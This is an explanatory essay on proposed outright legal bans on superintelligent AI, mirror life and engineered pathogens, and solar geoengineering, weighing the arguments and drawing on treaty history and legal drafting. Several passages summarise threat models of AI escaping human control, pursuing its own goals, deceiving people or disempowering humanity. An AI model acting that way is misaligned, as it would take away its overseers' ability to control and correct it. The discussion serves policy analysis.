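# Red-line prohibitions on AGI, synthetic biology and geoengineering, and how they would be enforced

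## What a red-line prohibition is, and the three technologies it would cover

A red-line prohibition is a legal rule that forbids an activity outright, with no option of a licence, because a single failure could do irreversible harm worldwide. Scientists, lawyers and legislators have proposed such rules for artificial intelligence more capable than people, a small part of synthetic biology, and some kinds of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. Governments control most dangerous technologies with milder methods, such as licensing nuclear reactors, inspecting aircraft, testing medicines before sale and letting injured people sue. Advocates of a red line think those methods are inadequate when the world might not recover from the first serious accident.

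### The terms

"Existential" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Moderate global warming and a thinning ozone layer also affect everyone, but Bostrom classed them as endurable because humanity could recover or learn to cope. *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a law thesis (Arvidsson, 2023), uses a narrower definition that counts only the premature extinction of humanity. This excludes a world where people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

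A risk can count as existential given what people know at the time, even if it later proves to be no danger. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because decision-makers have only the best estimate available at the time. Legislators considering a ban also have to rely on such estimates.

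A red line is a limit that no one may cross, whatever the expected benefit, and a prohibition is its legal form. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, cites as a precedent the promises that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". That clause lets a developer with good enough safeguards continue past the threshold, so the pledge is closer to a voluntary licensing condition than to a red line.

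A moratorium is a prohibition that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligent AI and place a moratorium on other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). An earlier bill, which Sanders introduced in March, would impose only a moratorium, barring new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026).

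The label "prohibition" is not reliable. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains a one-sentence statement against developing superintelligence, but the signatories would lift the ban once most scientists agreed that developers could build such a system safely and control it, and the public firmly supported building it. Strictly, that is a moratorium, although its conditions are so demanding that it might never end.

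The milder tools differ in who decides whether an activity goes ahead. Under licensing, an official can approve it, with conditions, if the developer applies and shows that it is safe enough. Disclosure rules let the developer decide but require it to tell a regulator or the public what is under way. Liability also lets the developer decide, but makes it pay for any harm. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues separate tools that apply before deployment (registration, licensing and certification) from those that apply after a breach (fines and liability). They doubt that the second group is enough for high-stakes systems. A single scheme can combine all of these tools. The organisers of the Global Call want a treaty to list what is forbidden and national regulators to license advanced systems that stay below the line.

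### Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all of them. Drafters do not always distinguish the two. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would count a system as superintelligence even if it only matches people across a broad range of tasks.

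The fear is that AGI could cause a catastrophe in two ways. First, people could lose control of it. Software runs fast, and its owners can copy and edit it at will, so it might advance quickly from roughly human ability to far greater ability. If developers choose its goal badly, it may pursue that goal by destructive means that nobody foresaw, and people may no longer be able to stop it. Bostrom's example is a machine that, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Second, *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warns that one state or group with an obedient superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

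A large and senior part of the field seems to take the existential claim seriously, but nobody has a settled way to measure the probability. The same brief cites a survey in which leading AI researchers thought very good outcomes the most likely, but gave a 7% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome or existential catastrophe. That survey is more than a decade old and predates every system now in use. More recently, many researchers have put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, though estimates vary a great deal. Fifteen Nobel and Turing laureates, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have signed the Global Call. Their signatures are weaker evidence than they look, because the text also covers disinformation and mass unemployment, and a person can sign it without expecting human extinction.

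### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, systems or organisms, or the redesign of existing ones. Most work in the field produces medicines, materials and research tools. The proposed bans would cover only a few projects at the edge of the field, such as creating mirror life. Known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars, and a mirror organism would use the opposite forms. No one has made one. Immune systems and natural predators might largely fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. This concern is an inference from how immunity works, and nobody can test it directly without building a mirror bacterium.

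The older fear concerns engineered pathogens. Natural selection limits how destructive a disease can become, and the Future of Humanity Institute worries that a designer could escape those limits by combining high lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period, traits that occur separately in nature. The brief quotes a scenario by the American judge Richard Posner in which a terrorist releases a vaccine-proof smallpox in major airports and infects several thousand people. Each victim infects five or six others, and within a month there are more than 100 million cases. Starting from 5,000 cases, it would take about six rounds of infection to pass 100 million. Doing so within a month would require a new round every five days, but Posner's virus incubates for 12 to 14 days. A slower epidemic could still be catastrophic.

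A lethal virus could be created by accident as well as by malice. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. They then published the work openly. Such evidence makes mass death from an engineered virus credible. Extinction would also require scattered survivors to die out, which Posner asserts without supporting it.

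### Geoengineering

Geoengineering covers two different activities. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, by growing forests or by filtering it out with machines, and stores it. It works slowly, and people can usually stop a project that goes wrong before the damage spreads far. Solar geoengineering reflects sunlight away from the Earth, for example with sulphate particles in the stratosphere, and would quickly affect the whole planet. The argument about red lines is mostly about solar geoengineering.

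The Future of Humanity Institute judged in 2014 that the technology was already within reach, and that a single country suffering badly from warming might decide to use it alone. The brief lists drought, acid rain and ozone depletion as possible results. Stopping suddenly would also be dangerous, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two. If greenhouse gases had kept accumulating, the warming the particles had masked would return fast.

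These harms would be grave, but the case for calling them existential is weaker than it is for AGI or synthetic biology. When the brief discusses human survival rather than catastrophe, it names only those two. Bostrom lists ozone loss among the harms humanity can endure, and a failed cooling scheme could lead to extinction only through further events, such as famine followed by war between nuclear powers. Solar geoengineering is also unusual because its supporters propose it as a last resort against another global danger, so a ban could leave the world more exposed to that danger.

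### Why the three belong in one discussion

The Future of Humanity Institute grouped these technologies together, reasoning that governments can assess them in similar ways and that the sensible responses are often the same. With all of them, learning from mistakes may not work. Societies learned to manage fires, floods and car crashes by suffering many of them. Bostrom argued that there is no such opportunity to learn with existential risks, so precautions have to come first.

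A small number of actors could also cause the harm. One undetected group with modest equipment could be enough to engineer a dangerous virus. Solar geoengineering would more likely be carried out by a state, using aircraft that other states can see. Frontier AI currently needs very large data centres, which is why the March 2026 Senate bill targets their construction. Nuclear weapons, the usual comparison, need enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count, but biology has no equivalent material for them to track.

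Courts ordinarily repair harm by making the wrongdoer pay compensation, but some catastrophes would be too large to compensate. Using 2014 figures, the Future of Humanity Institute valued all future economic activity at more than $2,000 trillion, assuming world output of $70 trillion a year, a 3% discount rate and no growth. A catastrophe that destroyed a tenth of that would cost over $200 trillion, or about three years of world output. No company or insurer could pay such a judgment, and after an extinction no one would be left to collect it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI site, therefore argues that fines, liability and even prison cannot deter behaviour that ends human control irreversibly.

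Courts also struggle to act in advance. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asked judges in several countries to halt it because it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought the risk was zero. Arvidsson was interested in how hard it is for a court to check that. The judge depends on the small group of experts whose work is in dispute, and if nobody can quantify the danger, the judge may have to dismiss the case as speculative.

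### From relinquishment to red lines

The modern debate starts with Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy argued that the worst weapons of the twentieth century had needed scarce materials and a large government's resources, whereas genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would put comparable destruction within reach of small groups because they could produce things that copy themselves. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up certain lines of research altogether, and appealed mainly to conscience. Dixon (2000), in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*, reported a call for wider public debate and possibly for voluntary abstention, neither of which would make the research a crime.

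The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fear but opposed giving up whole fields. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that doing so would deny treatment to millions of sick people and drive the research underground, to the least responsible practitioners. He did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, under which engineers would not build physical devices able to replicate in the natural environment. This is a red line in today's sense, because it forbids one act and leaves the rest of the field open. Current proposals on mirror life owe more to Kurzweil's version of relinquishment than to Joy's.

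Two years later, Bostrom introduced the category of existential risk and questioned whether bans could prevent it. He wrote that an imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could kill everyone. He preferred to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and in 2002 he counted superintelligence among those worth having early because it could help with the other risks. The 2014 Oxford brief replaced Joy's three technologies with a list that included geoengineering. It made modest proposals, which were more research, a confidential line for reporting safety concerns, and compulsory insurance for risky laboratories. Lawyers took up the subject late. The United Nations had acknowledged existential risk by 2021 in the Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda*, but in 2023 Arvidsson still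 found legal strategies among the least developed parts of the subject.

Since then, most calls for outright bans have concerned AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes a meeting in Beijing where Turing Award winners Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao asked for limits on AI development. In 2025, the Global Call urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. When Sanders announced his bill in September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

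### The parts a ban needs

The organisers of the Global Call want any treaty to rest on a list of prohibitions, a means of verification and an independent body to oversee it. A working ban in any of the three fields needs those and two things more:

1. A defined line. Developers, inspectors and judges must be able to tell which side of it a given act falls on, preferably by measuring something.
2. An enforcer with authority over the people who might cross it. In the Global Call this is a combination of national regulators and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
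3. A way to detect breaches. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) adds that reports of real incidents are needed to refine the line as well as to police it. The burden can also fall on the developer: IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the text that came out of the Beijing meeting, would make developers show in advance that their systems will not cross.
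4. A consequence, such as closure, fines or prison, that arrives early enough to prevent the harm.
5. A condition for lifting the ban, or, if it is permanent, a procedure for amending it when the science changes.

The best-known proposals each include some of these. The superintelligence statement names a target and the conditions for lifting the ban, but doesn't specify who would enforce it or how. The Global Call's organisers describe enforcers, audits and penalties in some detail, but they don't endorse any specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

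## The case for banning, the case against, and what past bans achieved

A ban with all of these parts would take a lot of money and political effort, so its advocates first have to show that strict regulation would not be enough. They argue that governments should forbid the activity before anyone tries it because the harm would be irreversible, many separate actors could each cause it, and ordinary regulation improves by studying accidents. Critics dispute each of these premises, and both sides cite history.

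### Irreversible harm

Advocates argue that governments should ban a technology when in doubt about its safety, because they can reverse a mistaken ban after losing some years of benefits but cannot undo the harm from permitting a fatal technology.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for banning superintelligent AI. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the online magazine *Persuasion* in June, Miotti (2026) argued that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives outside human control and that no technical solution is in sight. Developers grow AI systems from data and do not understand how they work inside. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in *TIME* in September, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

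Opponents reply that a ban also harms the people who would have benefited from the technology. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake". It said that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. A ban on solar geoengineering might even deprive people of protection against climate change, itself a global danger.

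The case for banning advanced AI depends heavily on the size of the risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the technology would prevent five million deaths a year and a ban would delay it by ten years, so that 50 million more people would die. In a world of eight billion people, the ban would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost to the delay, ignoring future generations. Someone who puts the risk at 10% will think a ban could easily do that, but for someone who puts it at 0.1%, even a ban that eliminated the risk would not save enough lives.

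Well-informed people disagree widely about the danger from AI. After several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligence. The economist Noah Smith objected in *My thoughts on AI safety*, on his blog Noahpinion, that people can imagine unforeseen catastrophes from almost any technology, including video games and universal literacy. This is a good objection to banning a technology merely because it might cause harm, but it is weaker where scientists can describe how the harm would happen, as they can for mirror bacteria.

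### Many actors

The second premise rests on a calculation. If each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of causing the disaster, and their failures are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With ten actors at 2% each, the chance of disaster is about 18%, even though each actor could truthfully tell a regulator that its own project was 98% safe.

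| Chance that each actor fails | 5 actors | 10 actors | 50 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |

The formula magnifies whatever estimate goes into it, so it cannot settle the argument about probabilities. It also assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful for AI because rival companies train similar systems by similar methods, and a flaw in one may be present in all. If ten companies would either all fail or all succeed together, the total risk is 2% rather than 18%. The true figure is probably between the two. The risks from laboratories working on different organisms are closer to independent. For solar geoengineering, the formula gives the chance that at least one government decides to start, because a second programme would add little once the first was running.

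The treaty proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, starts from the idea that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Advocates therefore argue that a ban has to cover the whole world. ITIF opposes a ban because it expects China to carry on whatever the United States does, so an American ban would give up the lead without removing the danger. Kurzweil had raised much the same objection to relinquishment.

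Suppose a ban stops nine of the ten actors, and the tenth, now working in secret and in a hurry, becomes more careless. This objection succeeds if the tenth actor's chance of failure rises above 18%, because the ban has then made the world less safe.

One reply is that nobody would want to be the tenth actor. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The book argues that building superintelligence would be suicide, and that leaders who understood this would not defect. But a ban has to bind leaders who disagree, and they are the most likely to go ahead.

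Miotti's more practical reply is that countries inside an agreement could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside it. They could do this because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. Large data centres also draw as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. Miotti admits that these measures may stop working within a few years if better algorithms and smaller hardware bring the necessary resources within reach of terrorists. Biology has already reached that point, since it has no comparable supply chain to restrict.

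Miotti also cites nuclear weapons, which no one has detonated in a conflict since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Miotti thinks building superintelligence would itself be the catastrophe. The relevant test is therefore how many states have built nuclear weapons, rather than how many have used them. Treaties limited their spread but didn't stop it, and nine states now have them.

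### Learning from accidents

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the third premise. In 2024 he compared urgent calls to control superhuman AI to a hypothetical demand in 1925 to make aircraft safe when carrying hundreds of passengers across an ocean at nearly the speed of sound. No one could have met that demand before the turbojet existed. Engineers made jets safe by building and improving them over decades, and LeCun expects AI to become safe the same way. On this view, a ban would stop the only process that could produce a safe design.

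The comparison works as long as small failures come before large ones. An early jet that crashed killed the people on board, and investigators could study the wreckage. Today's AI systems also fail in small, instructive ways, though it is unclear whether a much more capable system would fail in similar ways. If a mirror bacterium escaped and could spread, there might be no smaller failure beforehand to serve as a warning. Solar geoengineering lies in between. A small release could teach researchers about particles and clouds, but they would need something close to full deployment to see how the climate responds.

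LeCun also thought the dangerous machines were a long way off. That was easier to believe in 2024 than in April 2026, when, according to Miotti, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks.

A ban can also last longer than the reasons for it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The usual remedy is a moratorium. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A fixed end date guarantees a fresh decision, but no one can know now whether safety research will be ready by then. Ending the moratorium on a condition such as scientific consensus removes the need to guess a date, but a determined minority could withhold consensus indefinitely.

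### What evaluations of treaties found

The broadest evidence on whether international agreements work is a synthesis that Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published in 2022. They gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, and pooled the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. The researchers found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security.

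Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, among treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body showed any promise. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Some agreements may have done harm. The researchers linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, possibly because repressive governments got diplomatic credit for signing and faced few consequences for ignoring the text. Effects also seemed to shrink as more countries joined the negotiations.

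This suggests that a universal declaration with a monitoring body would not be enough, but the evidence is not decisive. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers have measured the effects of very few. Governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already mean to keep, in which case the sanctions would not explain why those treaties work. An average also hides exceptions. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) treats that environmental treaty as a model for governing drug-resistant infections, and its co-authors include Hoffman and Poirier.

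### The Montreal Protocol

That treaty phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols, foams and electronics. The first commitments were much weaker than a ban. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed how CFCs could destroy ozone, but the Vienna Convention of March 1985 only committed governments to protect the ozone layer and share research. Two months later British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The 1987 protocol required a 50% cut in five CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on three halons, a related group of chemicals. Later meetings turned these limits into a phase-out, which developed countries had to complete by the end of 1993 for halons and the end of 1995 for CFCs.

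OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) cites a projection that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 with no controls and double under the original 1987 text. Under the tighter rules in place after 1992, the increase would peak at about 10%. The parties could tighten the rules quickly because, once they agreed to speed up the schedule for a listed chemical, the change bound every member six months later without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still required a formal amendment.

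The Montreal Protocol used trade rules to discourage production from moving to countries outside it. From January 1990, members could not import the main CFCs and halons from non-members unless those countries could show that they were keeping to the protocol's limits. The protocol later banned exports of these chemicals to non-members, and then imports from them of products, such as refrigerators, that contained the chemicals. The parties also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided against it in 1993 because inspectors could not detect the traces at a reasonable cost.

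South Korea was making more of its own CFCs each year and could probably have become self-sufficient, but it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. India and China made their membership conditional on financial help. The other parties created a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of complying, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. The OECD could not separate the effect of the trade rules from that of the money, but concluded that together they gave countries a strong reason to join.

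The ban also turned out to be cheap. American industry had insisted it had no affordable alternatives, but by October 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, said it could bring substitutes to market within five years, given the right incentives. Some replacements saved money. Texas Instruments cut its costs by over $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the danger was easy to explain, that scientists agreed on its cause, and that most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs.

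China nearly doubled its consumption of the main chemicals between 1986 and 1994, which the rules allowed. Compliance was also imperfect. Smuggling was profitable in the 1990s, and in 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The ozone layer is nevertheless recovering, and the 2025 Antarctic hole was among the smallest in decades. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that scientists are losing the means to track the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that emissions from chemicals still used as industrial feedstock, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

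### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, had a very different history. The United States announced the end of its germ weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks soon afterwards. The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its programme a few months before signing. The whole programme was illegal from 1975, when the treaty came into force.

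Much of the Soviet biological weapons programme operated behind a civilian front called Biopreparat. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, says Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, and that genuine civilian work was never much more than 15% of the activity at any site. Leitenberg gives a lower figure of 40 to 50 facilities for the entire programme, perhaps because some of Davis's sites were workshops and garages, but agrees that it was enormous. Soviet planners kept factories ready to produce thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order, and by 1990 they had tested 13 agents. The programme also took up new science quickly. While Western biologists were debating the safety of recombinant DNA (splicing genes between organisms), the Soviet Union had already started a project called FERMENT to use it for weapons, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time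 and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

Western governments missed nearly all of this for more than fifteen years. Davis partly blames the treaty, because after 1972 these governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved their specialists to other work. Even an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 did not change their minds. The secret came out in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain.

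Exposure did not end the programme either. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to close it, but left the same officers in charge. Talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of them were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Russia says it has no biological weapons, but Western officials still have doubts, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

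The treaty is a strong example for supporters of displacement arguments, because it bound countries that had already decided to stop and gave a temporary monopoly to one that had not. However, the Soviet programme dated from 1928 and might well have grown without the treaty. The ban also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for their demands in the 1990s, and Western aid later helped convert many of the civilian sites to legitimate work.

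### Cloned humans and gene-edited babies

Bans on human reproductive cloning seem to have worked. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and there is still no verified case of a cloned child. There has never been a global treaty, though. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001, but other states, including the United States, wanted it to forbid cloning embryos for medical research as well. The negotiators could not agree, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. A treaty limited to reproductive cloning might have passed, since hardly any government wanted to defend the practice.

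Laws against human cloning probably helped prevent it, but it is hard to say how much, because people had little reason to try it anyway. Making Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts, and the Chinese team that cloned monkeys in 2018 used more than 60 surrogate mothers to produce two surviving animals. A doctor who tried this with women would cause many miscarriages and probably the deaths of infants. Almost no one needs cloning to have a child, so there was also little money in breaking the law.

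Gene editing was easier and more tempting. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child was born the following year. Official Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade the procedure but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan under a general law against practising medicine without a licence. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

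Nearly every fertility clinic in the world had kept to the rule, but a small team broke it. Other scientists and the public found out after the twins were born, when the changes were already permanent and could pass to the girls' own children. One breach, followed by prison and a stronger law, is a tolerable record for a medical ethics rule. A similar breach of a ban on mirror life might do so much harm that nobody would be able to strengthen the ban afterwards.

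### Technologies that nobody built

These cases all concern bans that people noticed. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas compiled a long list of less visible cases, in which governments or companies considered a technology and then delayed or dropped it. States have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust" even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never carried out.

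Maas warns that restraint is hard to observe. Abandoned weapons proposals get less attention than new weapons, and some stay in classified files. Historians who find one may assume the technology would never have worked. He therefore thinks people underestimate how often restraint has happened and are too pessimistic about its chances.

The same difficulty weakens the evidence in the other direction. If nobody built a technology, it is hard to prove that caution stopped them rather than cost, bureaucratic rivalry or bad engineering, and Maas accepts that motives were often mixed. Nuclear-powered aircraft were both dangerous and very expensive. Many of his examples are also decisions by a single government, which are weak evidence about whether the whole world can hold back. Maas does not think the record transfers easily to AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time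 to pay off and had no profitable uses in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public found it repellent. In his view, AI has these features weakly or not at all.

### What the successes had in common

The two clearest successes, the bans on CFCs and cloning, required people to give up little. Industry found substitutes for CFCs, and few people wanted clones. A ban on mirror life would also require little sacrifice, since no one yet earns a living from it. A ban on superintelligence would require much more, because several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, although ordinary AI that stays below the red line could serve as a partial substitute. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is in principle a substitute for solar geoengineering, but a government desperate enough to spray particles into the stratosphere will probably have concluded that emissions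 cuts came too late.

Both rules also forbade something specific. Customs officers could test for a listed chemical, and a doctor knows whether an embryo is a clone. The Soviet programme was much harder to identify as a weapons programme, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax.

Only the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members and paid poorer countries to join. This fits what Hoffman and colleagues found about enforcement, and the same approach could suit AI while a few companies still control the supply of chips. It would do little to stop a private laboratory from making a virus, because the laboratory has no export trade to lose. The treaty also requires regular scientific reviews so that members can change the rules as knowledge improves. These reviews now extend to geoengineering, and the 2026 edition of the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, by the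 World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, covers how injecting particles into the stratosphere would affect the ozone layer.

Both bans could tolerate violations, and this last common feature is the hardest to reproduce. Smuggled CFCs delayed the ozone layer's recovery but did not prevent it, and a cloned baby would have been a scandal but not a threat to the species. An imperfect ban can still reduce an existential risk, although Bostrom concluded from these cases that such bans are of little use against one. If 100 actors each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 87%. A ban that stops 95 of them cuts it to 10%, provided the remaining five are as careful as the rest. If those five are the reckless ones, each with a 20% chance of causing a disaster, it is still 67%.

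## Ways to define a red line in law

A legislature can define what it forbids by a result, such as extinction; a capability, such as a missile's range; an input, such as plutonium; an act, such as selling a certain product; or a purpose, such as making weapons. Laws often combine these methods, each of which has different weaknesses.

### Outcome

Campaigners often define what they want to ban by its result. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by the lawyer Katalina Hernandez, argues against this. If a law bans AI that "could lead to human extinction", she writes, nobody can show that a company broke it until people are dead, and by then no court is left to enforce it. She argues that the law should instead forbid measurable precursors. Her illustrative examples are an AI system's ability to copy itself without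 help, gather resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

European regulators can already fine a company for poor data security before anyone steals the data. Criminal law uses vaguer terms, but Hernandez points out that society survives a wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, and that the threat of prison makes people keep their distance from the line. She expects an AGI ban to follow European product-safety law and rely on fines. Companies would then obey its wording while defeating its purpose, as multinationals do with tax law, and she thinks humanity cannot risk a ban that is "80% avoided".

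A law against creating a risk can be enforced before any harm occurs, which is why police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone. The harder problem is proving a violation, because an inspector would have only an estimated probability to go on, and experts disagree widely about it.

American law has an example of a risk-based rule that failed. The Armed Career Criminal Act lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for conduct that posed "a serious potential risk" of injury. The Supreme Court struck that clause down in 2015 for its "hopeless indeterminacy", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025). The clause had forced judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court did not object to juries weighing the risk of what a defendant had actually done, so a ban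 on AI that poses a serious risk of extinction might survive, but every trial under it would depend on competing forecasts.

One reader doubted that anyone proposes such bans, since most proposals he had seen limited chips or computing power. Hernandez conceded that her claim was too broad and that she had mainly meant advocacy and outreach. But Sanders and Casar's bill comes close to an outcome rule. It would cover AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which is worded as a capability but could be conclusively tested only if an AI actually disempowered humanity.

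### Capability

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 countries that dates from 1987, puts its tightest limits on exports of rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Engineers can estimate both figures from a design, so officials can apply the limits before a launch.

A clear number is also easy to design around. Russia and India originally gave their BrahMos cruise missile a range of 290 km, just under the MTCR threshold, and tested a longer-range version within a year of India's joining the MTCR in 2016. A number can also become outdated. No one disputes that large military drones now cross the same line as missiles, but the United States, a powerful member, wants to sell them and no longer wants the rule. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that the United States decided on its own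 in September 2025 to review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft. That could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* defends looser rules by arguing that supplying American missiles and drones to chosen countries now improves security.

A capability rule for AI has the advantage of not having to mention general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that systems well short of AGI could be dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already tie extra safeguards to specific abilities. However, an AI model or a mirror bacterium can be tested only after someone has made it, so the forbidden system or organism already exists by the time an inspector finds a breach.

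### Inputs and precursors

Controlling the ingredients lets inspectors act earlier. Hernandez takes nuclear treaties as her model. She writes that they ban specific precursors with clear thresholds, and cites 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, missiles with a payload above 500 kg and a range above 300 km, and nuclear tests of any yield.

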